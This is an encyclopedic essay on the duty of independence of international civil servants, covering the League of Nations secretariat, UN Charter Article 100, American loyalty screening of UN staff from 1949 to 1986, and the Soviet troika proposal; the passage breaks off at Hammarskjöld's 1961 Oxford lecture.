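# The loyalty of international civil servants who are nationals of rival states

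## The duty of independence and its origins, 1919 to 1946

An international civil servant works for an international organisation and answers only to it. These officials make up the secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares the organisation's meetings, writes its reports and carries out its decisions. The United Nations (UN) has a secretariat, as do most of the several hundred other organisations founded by states. Nearly every official is also a citizen of a member state, and some member states are rivals that spy on one another and sometimes fight. Since 1920, organisations have usually dealt with this by letting officials keep their citizenship but requiring them to serve only the organisation while they hold the post.

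A delegate speaks for a government and takes its instructions. The executive head, usually called the secretary-general or director-general, runs the secretariat and has the same duty of independence as the staff, but owes the job to governments. In 1945 the United Nations Preparatory Commission, which was responsible for turning the new UN Charter into a working organisation, concluded that a Secretary-General would need seven votes in the Security Council, including those of all the permanent members, before the General Assembly could make the appointment. A second term would require the same votes. Ordinary officials do not need governments' votes, because the Secretary-General appoints them.

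Some experts serve an organisation in a personal capacity without joining its staff. According to the record of a United Nations debate in 1948, the members of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions decided on behalf of the General Assembly, not their governments. Czechoslovakia, where a new government had seized power that year, wanted one member, Jan Papanek, removed because he no longer had its confidence. At the UN budget committee's *Hundred and Twenty-Third Meeting*, the chairman noted that some delegates had supported the request while others had cited the experts' independence. Pellet (1979) reports in *A propos de l'affaire Dumitrescu à l'UNESCO* that the UN refused the request after stormy debates.

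### The rules and their sanctions

The main rule is Article 100 of the United Nations Charter. Under its first paragraph, the Secretary-General and the staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any ..." or any other outside authority in their work, and must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials responsible only to the organisation. Under the second, each member state undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence how the staff carry them out. On this wording, the attempt alone breaks the Charter, whether a government presses its citizen in the secretariat or an official asks the embassy for guidance.

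Article 101 has the Secretary-General appoint staff under regulations made by the General Assembly. Its third paragraph makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount test. Its second requirement is that the Secretary-General pay "due regard" to recruiting on a wide geographical basis. This clause led to geographical distribution, the UN practice of setting a target range of posts for nationals of each member state. The Preparatory Commission thought that merit and geography could "in large measure be reconciled". The General Assembly later added the principle that no post should be the exclusive preserve of any one state.

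Every official also takes an oath or makes a declaration. In the 1945 version, the official promised to work and behave "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". Under the Commission's draft staff rules, anyone with an appointment of two years or more had to resign from any other job, public or private. No official could accept an honour, gift or fee for services rendered during the appointment, and anyone who stood for political office had to leave. The Commission asked officials to detach themselves from national prejudices and narrow national interests, but not to stop caring about their own countries, whose "higher interest" it believed they served by serving the UN.

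Immunity protects officials who keep that promise. Article 105 of the Charter gives staff the privileges and immunities they need to work independently. Dag Hammarskjöld (1961), then Secretary-General, explained in his lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* that the founders foresaw clashes between an official's position and that of the official's own country. The protection is narrower than a diplomat's. Under a draft convention in the Preparatory Commission's report, even the most senior officials could not claim immunity in their own country's courts for matters unconnected with their duties. Immunity belongs to the organisation, so the Secretary-General may, and sometimes must, waive it.

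The organisation itself disciplines officials who break its rules. A United Nations legal survey of the later 1980s describes a staff member who gave colleagues an unofficial early version of a government's proposal without telling them where it came from or asking his superiors. The Secretary-General found that the man had let himself be used for unauthorised communication between a delegation and the secretariat, and censured him in writing. The Secretary-General can dismiss an official outright for serious misconduct. The official can then complain to an administrative tribunal, an international court that hears disputes between staff and their employer.

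The organisation can do much less against a government. Article 100 sets no penalty for a state that breaches it, so the organisation can mostly only protest. Under the draft convention of 1945, it could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion in disputes over immunity, and both sides would have to accept the opinion. In the 1980s, when the Secretary-General reported that states were respecting staff immunities less and less, the General Assembly repeatedly called on him to take the matter up in person.

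In *The international civil service*, the lawyer Tavadian (2024) points out that officials owe their independence to the organisation and not to any government. The restraint required of a state is likewise owed to the organisation and the other member states, not to the official. The organisation therefore acts as a buffer between officials and governments. If a government could enforce an official's duties in its own courts, it could threaten its citizens on the staff with legal action whenever their work displeased it.

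Most organisations have written similar rules. Tavadian compared the legal texts of 35 of them and found that nearly all require integrity, loyalty, independence and impartiality, the standards that an advisory board of the UN system had set out in 1954. Pellet names Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, as an exception. Its much weaker clause said only that staff acted "as international officials". Although most organisations use similar wording, Tavadian finds no common definition of independence, and one organisation may treat as routine what another regards as a violation.

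### Contracts and the way home

Much of the argument over independence concerns who controls officials' careers. A career appointment is a contract without an end date, meant to free the official from dependence on any government. A fixed-term appointment ends on a set date and carries no right to renewal. Secondment is the loan of a government employee to an organisation for a fixed time, with a right to return to the government post.

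The Preparatory Commission wanted most staff to be career officials. After probation they would receive indefinite contracts, reviewed every five years, while directors and other senior officials would serve renewable terms of up to five years. The Commission's rule that longer-serving staff resign from other employment is hard to reconcile with long secondments, and the tribunals later had to decide when a secondment was valid. According to Tavadian, the UN generally discourages secondment, whereas NATO, Interpol and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe use it heavily.

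Pellet explains that the form of contract matters because officials who cannot expect a career in the secretariat depend on their governments for support when their contracts come up for renewal, and for a job afterwards. These officials can work out what would please their governments without being instructed.

There are also respectable arguments for employing officials without permanent contracts. Pellet quotes the annual report of 1978, in which the Secretary-General asked for a balance between career staff and officials on loan, partly to keep the secretariat in touch with the realities of international affairs. According to the UN's legal survey, another Secretary-General told a General Assembly committee in 1986 that independence did not necessarily depend on a permanent contract. He said it depended on officials being responsible only to the Secretary-General and knowing that the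 organisation would protect staff from interference and prosecution. This argument is fair for officials who intend to stay, but weaker for those who must go home when their contracts end.

### How loyalty fails

People who say that an international official is "not loyal" can mean different things. The plainest meaning is that the official takes instructions from their own government, such as what to leave out of a report or whom to recommend for a post. Article 100 addresses this case directly, and a supervisor has some chance of noticing it because the instructions distort the official's work.

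An official can also do the work well while passing information home, and colleagues may notice nothing wrong for years. To guard against this, the 1945 rules required officials to exercise "utmost discretion" about official business and banned them from publishing anything about the UN's activities without permission. Because the Secretary-General would hear the secrets of many governments, the Preparatory Commission also thought that no member state should offer him a government position, at least not immediately after he left office, if his confidential knowledge might embarrass other members.

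Honest officials may also be distrusted. They take no instructions and leak nothing, but governments discount their work because of their nationality. Article 100 offers no remedy, since nobody has broken it, yet this distrust can do as much damage as betrayal. The Preparatory Commission opened its chapter on staffing by warning that the secretariat could not do its job "unless it enjoys the confidence of all the Members". An oath and a disciplinary code act on officials' conduct, and only indirectly on what a suspicious government thinks of that conduct. The suspicion can also come from an official's own government, as Papanek found when his government disowned him.

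### The League of Nations secretariat

Before the First World War, international offices were small, and a single country often ran them. The Swiss postal administration supervised the bureau of the Universal Postal Union. At the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, 42 of the 53 staff were Italian, and Tavadian judges that the institute had in effect lost its international character.

When the victors of the war founded the League of Nations in 1919, some expected to carry on much as before. Sir Maurice Hankey, a British official to whom the Allied powers had offered the post of Secretary-General, drew up a plan for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff. They would take turns as secretary to the League's Council, its executive body, under the Secretary-General's supervision. Supporters of this approach wanted each government to pay its own contingent and hold it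 responsible. Nobody would need to claim neutrality or have it tested, because everyone would know whom each secretary worked for.

Sir Eric Drummond, another British official, took the post and built a different kind of secretariat. He argued that earlier international conferences had suffered from poor preparation. He thought an impartial expert staff could set out the problem before the delegates met and identify the points on which governments already agreed. Afterwards, people who served all the members could carry out the decisions without national bias. The idea had some precedent, since the Allies had run much of their wartime supply through joint committees with permanent secretariats, and several people from those committees moved to the League. Drummond started recruiting before the peace treaty came into force. He told the *Manchester Guardian* in May 1919 that his staff would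 have to "divest themselves of national preconceptions".

The duty of independence got its classic wording in 1920, in a report that Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister, submitted to the Council of the League of Nations. Balfour wrote that members of the secretariat were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" and for the time being served only the League. He also held that no nation or group of nations should have a monopoly in supplying the staff. The Council approved the report, and staff regulations later turned the duty of independence into a ban on seeking or receiving outside instructions.

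A second report, named after the French delegate Georges Noblemaire, followed in 1921. His committee recommended competitive selection instead of patronage, and salaries high enough to attract people from the best-paid national civil services. It also warned against recruiting too heavily from national administrations, because it thought officials who hoped for promotion at home would be tempted to take their own country's side. Pellet made a similar argument about secondment nearly sixty years later.

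The staff's independence rested on internal rules. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, did not mention it, and Article 6 required the Council's approval for every appointment. Tavadian finds no evidence that Council members used this power to block candidates. But from the late 1920s several governments pressed Drummond to take officials from their own diplomatic services. Italy and Germany pressed hardest, and they had a good argument, because they had fewer nationals in the secretariat than France or Britain. Wide recruitment was supposed to make the staff more international, but it also gave both governments grounds for placing diplomats they could rely on. As the first generation of senior officials left, diplomats on secondment from Italy, Germany, Japan and Spain gradually replaced them.

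German pressure on international officials began while the country was still a republic, before the Nazis took power. Fascist Italy went furthest in its legislation. Pellet cites an Italian statute of 16 June 1927 as the only precedent for a later American bill that would have required citizens to get official clearance before working for an international organisation.

In 1932, a few months before Drummond left, his secretariat tightened its rules by requiring officials to sign a declaration that they would do their work "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", with only the League's interests in view. A separate provision covered the loyalty of the Secretary-General, which Tavadian takes as a strong hint that Drummond had doubts about his successor. Britain and France had dominated the League, and Joseph Avenol got the post largely because governments had an understanding that a Frenchman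 should follow a Briton. Any doubts Drummond had were justified, because Avenol committed the worst breach of loyalty in the League's history. In June 1940, with France beaten, he expelled the British officials from the League. He also privately pledged allegiance to Marshal Pétain, the new French leader, and offered to resign if Pétain wished it.

Hammarskjöld nonetheless concluded that the League had shown an independent secretariat to be workable and efficient. Pellet is more sceptical, with good reason. France and Britain dominated the League, and no rival ideology seriously challenged theirs inside it, so the staff served one outlook whether they were independent or not. The liberal democracies mostly respected the rule, which was easy for them because their own civil services already worked that way. The only Soviet official, an under-secretary-general, resigned in 1939 when the League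 expelled his country. William Rappard, a Swiss academic who had worked for the League, also recalled that in its first years governments thought it too unimportant to bother with. The League's early record is therefore decent evidence that people of many nationalities can work as one staff, but weak evidence about what happens when hostile great powers care a great deal about the result.

### San Francisco and London, 1945

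The founders of the UN wrote the rule into the Charter at the San Francisco conference in 1945. The draft that the great powers had prepared at Dumbarton Oaks the year before did not contain it. Accounts differ on who proposed it. Hammarskjöld credits the four sponsoring powers, China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Pellet, who cites the conference records, agrees. Tavadian names Canada, New Zealand and Uruguay. The first account seems better supported, and it matters for what came later because it means that the Soviet Union and China, then under its Nationalist government, helped propose the rule. The conference adopted the rule unanimously, and delegates disagreed only about how much detail on the secretariat belonged in the Charter.

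The League's staff regulations had bound only the officials, but governments now had a written duty of their own. The Secretary-General also no longer needed a council of states to approve each appointment.

The second change was challenged within months. In December 1945, at the Preparatory Commission's meetings in London, Yugoslavia proposed that every appointment to the secretariat should require the agreement of the candidate's own government. It argued, with some reason, that the secretariat needed the confidence of governments, and that a government could hardly have confidence in a citizen it considered an opponent. Prior agreement, in its view, would produce a staff that represented the member states adequately and that they could accept. Yugoslavia insisted that this would not affect Article 100, because governments would have a say only in the appointment, and officials would answer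 only to the UN once appointed.

Most member states rejected the proposal. They thought it extremely undesirable to give governments any particular right over appointments, because it would let them put indirect political pressure on the Secretary-General. Pellet adds that a government that chooses the candidates can make sure, at the time of hiring, that they will be docile. Influence over hiring is also hard to separate from influence over serving officials when contracts expire, since officials would depend on their government again at each renewal.

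Yugoslavia's proposal would have given each state a veto over the appointment of its own citizens, the people it could most easily frighten or reward. Supporters might have cited the League, where the Council had approved appointments for years without obvious abuse, but the Council acted as a body on candidates of every nationality. An official approved by Moscow might also have been easier for Moscow to trust and, for that reason, harder for Washington to trust. The majority's position still did not solve a real problem, because a government that distrusts its own national in the secretariat can refuse to deal with that person, whatever the rules on appointment.

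According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of Meetings* (1945), the Soviet delegate told the committee on 21 December that he regretted the loss of the Yugoslav text, and proposed another that would bar from the staff anyone who had discredited themselves through fascist or Nazi activities. China and Australia asked that the words also cover the aggressors in the Far East. The British delegate asked for an opening clause making the Secretary-General responsible for taking the necessary steps. With that amendment, the committee accepted the Soviet text unanimously. The UN therefore began with a political test for its recruits, which the Secretary-General, not any government, would apply.

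## American loyalty investigations of UN staff, 1949 to 1986

The United States, the UN's host country, was the first government to interfere with the UN secretariat on a large scale, and the officials it distrusted were its own citizens. Americans made up nearly half of the headquarters staff in New York, about 1,600 of 3,356 employees, according to figures in a personnel report issued in November 1953 (United Nations, 1953).

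Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, knew that he would have to hire many Americans quickly, so he asked the US government to help him find good ones. The government refused because, at that stage, it did not want to appear to influence his choices. Liberia's delegate quoted Lie's account of this at the UN General Assembly's *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953). He also quoted a senior UN official, who said that the UN had recruited in a hurry, often without adequate information. According to the official, many of the Americans whom the Senate later questioned had joined in that period, and most of them had come from US government service with nothing recorded against them.

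### The secret arrangement of 1949

In the autumn of 1949 the State Department began to worry that American communists had got into the secretariat, and it made a "secret arrangement" with Lie. The phrase comes from *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Matthews, 1953), a secret circular to 62 American diplomatic posts. Under the arrangement, the department gave Lie adverse comments on certain American employees and on some people he was considering hiring. Because the underlying information was classified, the department could comment only "in the most summary terms", which left Lie very little he could check.

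At the time Lie did not believe he had the authority to dismiss anyone for being a communist. According to Matthews, whenever Lie removed an American communist he had to rely on some other power in the staff regulations. Officials removed this way could contest the stated reason but had no way to answer the allegation that they were communists. The editors of the State Department's published papers found no document recording the arrangement, and later in 1953 the department's officials were still trying to work out how it had begun.

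The Secretary-General is responsible for choosing staff, and secret comments meant to keep particular people out of the secretariat are hard to reconcile with Article 100. They also resemble the say over appointments that Yugoslavia had sought in 1945, although Yugoslavia asked openly and on behalf of every member state. Lie did not think the United States was the only offender. He told the General Assembly that he had never been able to apply his recruitment procedures satisfactorily to Soviet staff, and he called this a violation of the secretariat's international character.

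### The hearings of 1952 and Lie's dismissals

In the summer of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York investigated the loyalty of American UN staff. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears witnesses in private and decides whether the evidence justifies criminal charges. This one charged nobody, but it issued a presentment, a formal written statement, that criticised the UN and the State Department. The Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which could not convict anyone, also held hearings. It could summon American staff members and ask whether they had ever belonged to the Communist Party or taken part in espionage.

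A number of the staff refused to answer questions under the Fifth Amendment, which allows witnesses to withhold testimony that might incriminate them. A federal court had convicted the leaders of the American Communist Party in 1949, so admitting to membership was risky even for someone who had done nothing else. A refusal was therefore poor evidence of spying, but this was a bad time to refuse. As Lie later reminded the Assembly, the Korean War had caused more than 130,000 American casualties, and fear of communist infiltration had been spreading in the United States for years.

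Lie suspended the staff who had refused, or put them on leave, and then dismissed them. The case against them rested on Staff Regulation 1.4, which required officials to avoid conduct that might reflect badly on their international status. Some of the other evidence in circulation was very thin. Poland was not a neutral critic, but at the UN General Assembly's *420th Plenary Meeting* (1953) its delegate read out a genuine passage from Lie's own report about one staff member. A witness with no connection to the UN had testified that a foreign spy told him something in 1937 about a man the witness believed to be this staff member.

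Lie wanted legal cover for what he was doing. A United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1952) records that on 20 October he appointed three lawyers to advise him. They were William Mitchell, a former US attorney general, Sir Edwin Herbert, Britain's wartime director of censorship, and P. Veldekens, a Belgian law professor. They told Lie it was of the first importance to dismiss, or refuse to hire, any American he had reasonable grounds to believe had engaged, was engaging or was likely to engage in espionage or subversive activities against the United States. They also said that the US government should give him the information he needed to decide, and that every member state should respect his independence in deciding.

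This test covered what a person might do in future, and it did not require a conviction or even a charge. The jurists also thought that Lie could end a permanent contract on grounds that the staff regulations did not list. *U.N. Judgment Day*, an American pamphlet in the CIA's archive that is hostile to the dismissed staff, quotes a *New York Times* summary of the jurists' advice. According to that summary, the United States, as host, had the right to insist that nobody it considered disloyal or subversive stay on the staff in the country.

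Other lawyers objected to the jurists' advice. Henri Rolin, a Belgian expert in international law, told his country's Senate that none of the three jurists was competent in the subject. A group of Canadian jurists wrote that the advice amounted to "almost complete surrender of independent standards of judgment" whenever the UN disagreed with a host country. Lie accepted only parts of the advice.

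### Executive Order 10422

The State Department acted on the jurists' advice at once. On 9 January 1953, in his last days in office, President Truman signed Executive Order 10422. It covered every US citizen the UN employed or was considering hiring. Other international organisations to which the United States belonged could join by arrangement. President Eisenhower amended the order on 2 June, after abolishing the loyalty boards for federal employees that the original order had relied on.

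Under the amended text, reproduced in the United Nations report, the Secretary-General first sent the Secretary of State the name and particulars of each American. The US Civil Service Commission then searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police, and made inquiries with the person's schools, former employers and referees. For contracts of up to ninety days, a search of government files was enough. The FBI carried out a full field investigation of all internationally recruited staff with longer contracts, and of anyone for whom the first search found damaging information.

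Damaging reports went to a new International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board, made up of at least three officials of the Civil Service Commission. The board gave the person under investigation a written statement of the allegations, in as much detail as it thought security allowed. The person could reply in writing and ask for a hearing, with a lawyer and the right to cross-examine witnesses. But the board could also rely on confidential information that the person never saw.

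The board had to decide "whether or not on all the evidence there is a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government. It could consider sabotage, espionage and treason, but also membership of any organisation that the Attorney General had listed as communist, fascist or subversive, or even "sympathetic association" with one. The order therefore tested loyalty to the United States, and an official could fail that test without ever having broken the UN oath, which demands loyalty to the UN.

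The board sent its conclusion as an advisory opinion to the Secretary of State, who forwarded it to the Secretary-General for the final decision. The board could also pass on damaging information before it had finished a case. By November 1953 Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie in April, had received no adverse opinions on anyone's loyalty. Investigators had forwarded other information they came across, such as convictions for crimes unrelated to subversion. Several other governments had also begun to send the UN damaging information about their own citizens on the staff.

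### Information or pressure

The American government defended itself by saying that it only supplied information. Secretary of State Dean Acheson made this argument in October 1952 in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to Senator Alexander Wiley* (1952). He accepted that Americans on the UN staff did not represent the United States and that Washington could not instruct them. He said his department told the UN what it knew about particular Americans, and that what the Secretary-General did with the information was "a matter for him to decide".

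Acheson also made an argument that did not depend on American interests. The UN was fighting communist aggression in Korea, and he did not see how a person who owed allegiance to Moscow's international communist organisation could serve the UN devotedly. This argument deserves some weight, because Article 100 rules out instructions from a party as much as from a government. It would have justified removing an official who took instructions from the party, but it gives much weaker support to an order under which past membership or sympathy could count against someone whose work was impartial.

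The claim that Lie was free to decide is weaker, and the best evidence against it comes from the State Department. Matthews wrote that the department expected and hoped its information would persuade Lie in each case. He pointed out that Lie would apply a slightly different test from the loyalty board's, and that this would help convince other states that Washington was not trying to destroy Lie's independence. The department had also asked Lie to hold back all new American appointments until the order was fully working. Lie welcomed the order in his reply but did not mention that request.

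Congress could also punish the UN if Lie kept Americans who had received adverse comments. Matthews thought it "inevitable" that Congress would withhold money, or make it illegal for Americans to work for the UN without clearance, if the General Assembly blocked the removal of subversive Americans. A senator had already introduced a bill with criminal penalties. Lie could legally disregard an adverse comment, but he would have risked the UN's finances to keep one employee, without being allowed to read that employee's file.

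### The General Assembly debate of 1953

The Assembly debated Lie's personnel policy in March 1953. Many delegates, including friends of the United States, were unhappy with it. The Belgian delegate said that the staff was demoralised. The Polish delegate claimed that Lie had dismissed about 200 people in a year, a figure that seems to cover far more than the loyalty cases. He also quoted a Swiss review's report that the new American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, had ordered FBI investigations in January. American employees, including those in UN offices outside the United States, had to give fingerprints and fill in questionnaires. The security of the host country does not easily explain why these requirements applied in Geneva.

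V. K. Krishna Menon of India made the most careful criticism, at the UN General Assembly's *422nd Plenary Meeting* (1953). He argued that fear of incrimination is different from having committed a crime, and questioned whether an employer should threaten dismissal to make people give up what they regard as a constitutional right. He noted that, by Lie's own account, nobody had brought a charge against any member of the secretariat, much less proved one. He had also found in the hearing records that a questioner asked a witness to choose between loyalty to the UN and the United States. Menon thought the UN ought to tell its staff how to answer that question.

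Britain was more sympathetic to Lie. Its delegate accepted his report with one or two reservations, and described the problem as how to balance the secretariat's independence with the security of member states, especially host countries.

India and eleven other states wanted a fifteen-member committee to study the whole question. The Assembly rejected this by 29 votes to 21, with 8 abstentions. It voted 41 to 13, with 4 abstentions, to adopt a text from the United States, Britain, France and ten others that quoted Articles 100 and 101 and expressed confidence that the Secretary-General would follow them. New Zealand and Lebanon voted for it but stated that their votes did not endorse Lie's report. The Assembly neither approved nor condemned the dismissals, and it left the tribunal to decide whether they were legal.

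### The tribunal's awards

Twenty-one dismissed Americans took their cases to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which ruled on 21 August 1953. The results depended largely on the type of contract.

| Type of case | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary appointment | 10 | 9 dismissals upheld, 1 staff member won |
| Permanent appointment, ended with notice or indemnity | 10 | All 10 staff members won |
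| Permanent appointment, summary dismissal | 1 | Sent back to an internal appeals board |

The staff regulations gave the Secretary-General wide discretion to end temporary appointments, and the tribunal would intervene only if he had acted from an improper motive. For permanent appointments, the regulations listed every permissible ground for termination, and the tribunal rejected the jurists' view that the Secretary-General could go beyond the list. The tribunal held that "unsatisfactory services" referred to an official's professional work, so it did not cover a refusal to testify before a Senate committee, and that the refusal was not serious misconduct either. It remarked that Lie had been unsure enough to consult three lawyers, and that he had paid the dismissed officials indemnities, which the rules forbade in cases of serious misconduct. It also held that membership of a political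 party was not in itself a ground for dismissal.

The tribunal declined to rule on the secret arrangement, saying it had no competence to judge whether an agreement between the Secretary-General and a member state was valid under the Charter. The dismissed staff won based on their employment contracts, and the tribunal did not resolve the question of American influence over the secretariat.

The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four of the eleven staff members who had won their cases. Hammarskjöld refused, as the tribunal's statute allowed, and the tribunal set compensation instead. The eleven awards ranged from $4,730 to $40,000 and totaled $170,730, on top of back pay and $300 each for legal costs. Hammarskjöld then proposed new grounds for ending permanent appointments, including conduct that fell short of the Charter's standard of integrity and facts from before the appointment that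 should have prevented it. He also proposed to ban political activity other than voting. He insisted that he had not tailored these proposals to any particular country, but they would have closed several of the gaps in the rules that had allowed the Americans to win.

### The attempt to withhold payment

The awards caused outrage in Washington. In September 1953 the Senate subcommittee began questioning the recipients, and its chairman said he wanted to know how much American money was going to communist agents. TIME's *United Nations* reported that when Hammarskjöld requested $179,420 from the General Assembly to cover the awards, the United States asked the Assembly to overrule the tribunal.

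Britain proposed sending the legal questions to the International Court of Justice. In November 1953, the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1953) called the main issues "political rather than legal" and the referral "unacceptable". The Assembly still referred the matter in December, asking whether it had the right "on any grounds" to refuse to give effect to a compensation award. It also capped future compensation at two years' net base salary in all but exceptional cases.

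According to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, the United States and Greece argued before the International Court of Justice that the Assembly could block the awards, while France, Britain and the Netherlands argued that it could not. In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the judges found by nine votes to three that the Assembly had no such right. The American judge, Green Hackworth, dissented, and the Soviet judge voted with the majority.

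The court found that the tribunal was a real court because its statute called its decisions judgments, made them "final and without appeal", and protected its members from removal by the Assembly. Its judgments therefore bound the parties, which were the staff member and the UN as a whole. The Secretary-General only represented the UN. The Assembly was also bound because it was an organ of the UN.

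The opposing governments pointed out that the Charter gives the Assembly control of the budget. The court replied that part of any budget goes to obligations the organisation has already incurred, which the Assembly must honour. The governments also argued that the Assembly could not create a body with power over itself. The court answered that national parliaments regularly set up courts whose decisions bind them. It added that the UN is immune from suit in national courts, so its staff would have no legal remedy without a tribunal. The League's Assembly had refused in 1946 to pay certain awards of its own tribunal, but the court set this precedent aside on the ground that the League was then winding itself up, under different rules.

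The UN paid the awards, and in 1956 several of the winners returned to the UN Administrative Tribunal to ask the UN to refund the American taxes on the money (*Judgement No. 67*).

### The UNESCO cases of 1955 and 1956

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) is based in Paris, so the United States could not invoke the rights of a host country there. Its Director-General in 1954 was Luther Evans, an American and former Librarian of Congress. That year, several American employees refused to answer the loyalty board's questions or to appear before it when it came to Paris. Evans concluded that they lacked the integrity the organisation required, and he let their fixed-term appointments expire.

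The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which also hears cases from UNESCO, ruled for the staff in 1955. In the case of Peter Duberg, it went further than the UN tribunal had, holding that a director-general who associated himself with carrying out a member government's policy misused his authority, which he held for exclusively international purposes. This answered the claim that Washington merely supplied information, because a director-general who enforced a government's policy broke the rule even if the government had done nothing wrong.

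UNESCO's governing board asked the International Court whether the tribunal had been entitled to hear four of the cases, since the contracts had simply run out. In October 1956 the court ruled that the tribunal had been entitled to hear them, because Evans had announced that staff who met the required standards would be offered new contracts, which gave the four an arguable legal claim. Most of the temporary staff in New York had lost their cases in 1953, so the UNESCO decisions gave officials on short contracts more protection than they had seemed to have, but only where the organisation had made them some promise.

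### The end of the screening

None of these rulings stopped the investigations. The tribunals could order an organisation to pay compensation, but they had no power over the US government, and Americans who wanted to work for international organisations continued to go through loyalty checks for another thirty years.

Two court rulings led the US government to give up the loyalty screening. David Ozonoff, a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization, challenged the check, and in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984) a federal appeals court in Boston held that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and association, even though the organisation made the final hiring decision. The order let the board count lawful associations against a candidate, which the Supreme Court had largely stopped the government from doing to its own employees in the 1960s. In *Hinton v. Devine*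 (1986) a federal district court in Pennsylvania also found the order unconstitutional.

Both judgments were based on the rights of American citizens against their own government, not on Article 100. Officials from a country without independent courts would not have had this remedy. The courts could forbid the government to apply Executive Order 10422 but could not repeal it, so its text remained in place after the programme ended. After 1986 the order no longer controlled which Americans an international organisation could hire.

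## The Soviet claim that no official is neutral, and Hammarskjöld's reply, 1960 to 1961

The American loyalty investigators had distrusted particular members of the United Nations staff, but in September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, attacked the whole secretariat. He argued that it would serve the West no matter who ran it, and he proposed abolishing the post of Secretary-General.

### The Congo operation

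The dispute grew out of events in the Congo, which became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960. Belgian troops soon returned, the province of Katanga seceded, and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, asked the UN for soldiers. On 13 July the Security Council authorised Dag Hammarskjöld to give the Congolese government "such military assistance, as may be necessary", in consultation with that government. Within two months the government had split between Lumumba and President Joseph Kasavubu, who each claimed to lead it and were backed by different member states. UN troops closed the airport and the radio station in the capital, Leopoldville, which made it harder for Lumumba to reach his supporters in the provinces. His enemies murdered him in January 1961.

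On 23 September 1960 Khrushchev told the UN General Assembly (1960) that Hammarskjöld condemned the colonial powers only formally and followed their line in practice. He said Western countries exploited the office by nominating candidates who suited them. He added that the staffing of the UN was "also one-sided", but gave no figures.

Hammarskjöld refused to resign, telling the Assembly on 3 October, "It is very easy to resign; it is not so easy to stay on." He said he would stay for the nations that saw the UN as their best protection, for as long as they wanted him. The Associated Press analyst Roberts reported in *Russia's Motives At the UN* that Hammarskjöld thought the attack on his office, more than the attack on himself, threatened the organisation's future.

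### Three heads instead of one

Khrushchev wanted three people to run the secretariat together. One would represent the members of the Western military blocs, one the socialist states and one the neutral states. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian sledge pulled by three horses.

In his speech, Khrushchev promised a "definite guarantee" that the UN's executive would never work to the detriment of any of the three groups. He did not mention a veto, but the guarantee would hold only if each group's representative could stop the other two. Time's *The Three Horses* reported in June 1961 that the three would have to be unanimous, and a United Nations chronology describes the plan as a three-man directorate "with a built-in veto".

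The permanent members of the Security Council could already block the Council's decisions, but once the Council had decided something, the Secretary-General carried it out. Under the troika, each bloc's representative could also have stopped a decision from being carried out, for example by refusing to agree on which troops to send or which Congolese politician to consult. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but a bloc that lost a vote there could have used its seat in the secretariat to keep the Assembly's decision from being carried out.

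Khrushchev explained his reasons more bluntly the next day to Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president. According to the Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), he said the Americans wanted to keep the UN as a branch of the State Department. He also said that he had nothing against Hammarskjöld personally, and that Moscow would not have objected if the Western states had chosen him as their member of the three.

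Khrushchev's tone changed after Lumumba's death. In *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (February 1961), notes for a letter to Asian and African governments, he accused Hammarskjöld of killing Lumumba. But he still maintained that any single successor would be a "stooge" of the colonial powers, so a new Secretary-General would not have satisfied him.

Eleanor Roosevelt, the former American First Lady, gave a less flattering explanation in a newspaper column in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1960), writing that Khrushchev lacked a majority in the UN and wanted the influence of one. This is plausible, although Khrushchev told Nasser that the Americans had already lost their obedient majority to the Asian, African and socialist countries. If he believed that, he was also offering the West a veto over the new majority.

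Khrushchev wanted the same arrangement for arms control. After meeting him in Vienna in June 1961, President Kennedy briefed congressional leaders. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kennedy's report that Khrushchev insisted on a troika for a nuclear test ban and said that there was no such thing as a neutral person. Khrushchev regarded international control without full disarmament as a form of espionage. The State Department told its embassies that this "three-headed monster" raised fundamental doubts about whether reliable control was feasible.

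### The argument and its steps

The most famous version of the Soviet claim comes from the American columnist Walter Lippmann, who interviewed Khrushchev in the spring of 1961 at what Time describes as Khrushchev's Black Sea villa. Lippmann quoted him as saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". The conclusion that Moscow no longer believed in an impartial civil servant was Lippmann's own.

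Khrushchev never set out his case as a formal argument, but his various remarks add up to one:

1. Everyone has political loyalties.
2. Where a job leaves room for choice, those loyalties decide what an official does.
3. Therefore no secretariat can be impartial, whatever oath its staff have taken.
4. A secretariat that cannot be impartial is fair only if the rival blocs share control of it equally.

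The fourth step needs its own argument, because someone could accept the other three and prefer a different remedy. One alternative was to give the secretariat so little discretion that its loyalties would hardly matter. Hammarskjöld saw this possibility too, and thought critics of the secretariat must want either to reduce it to the clerical role of the League's staff or to put its leaders under special controls.

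### What Hammarskjöld accepted and what he denied

Hammarskjöld replied in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, which he opened by citing Lippmann's article. He said that many people, "communist and non-communist alike", held the attitude it described, though he did not vouch for the article as an account of Soviet policy. He said that if these people were right, the world was back in 1919.

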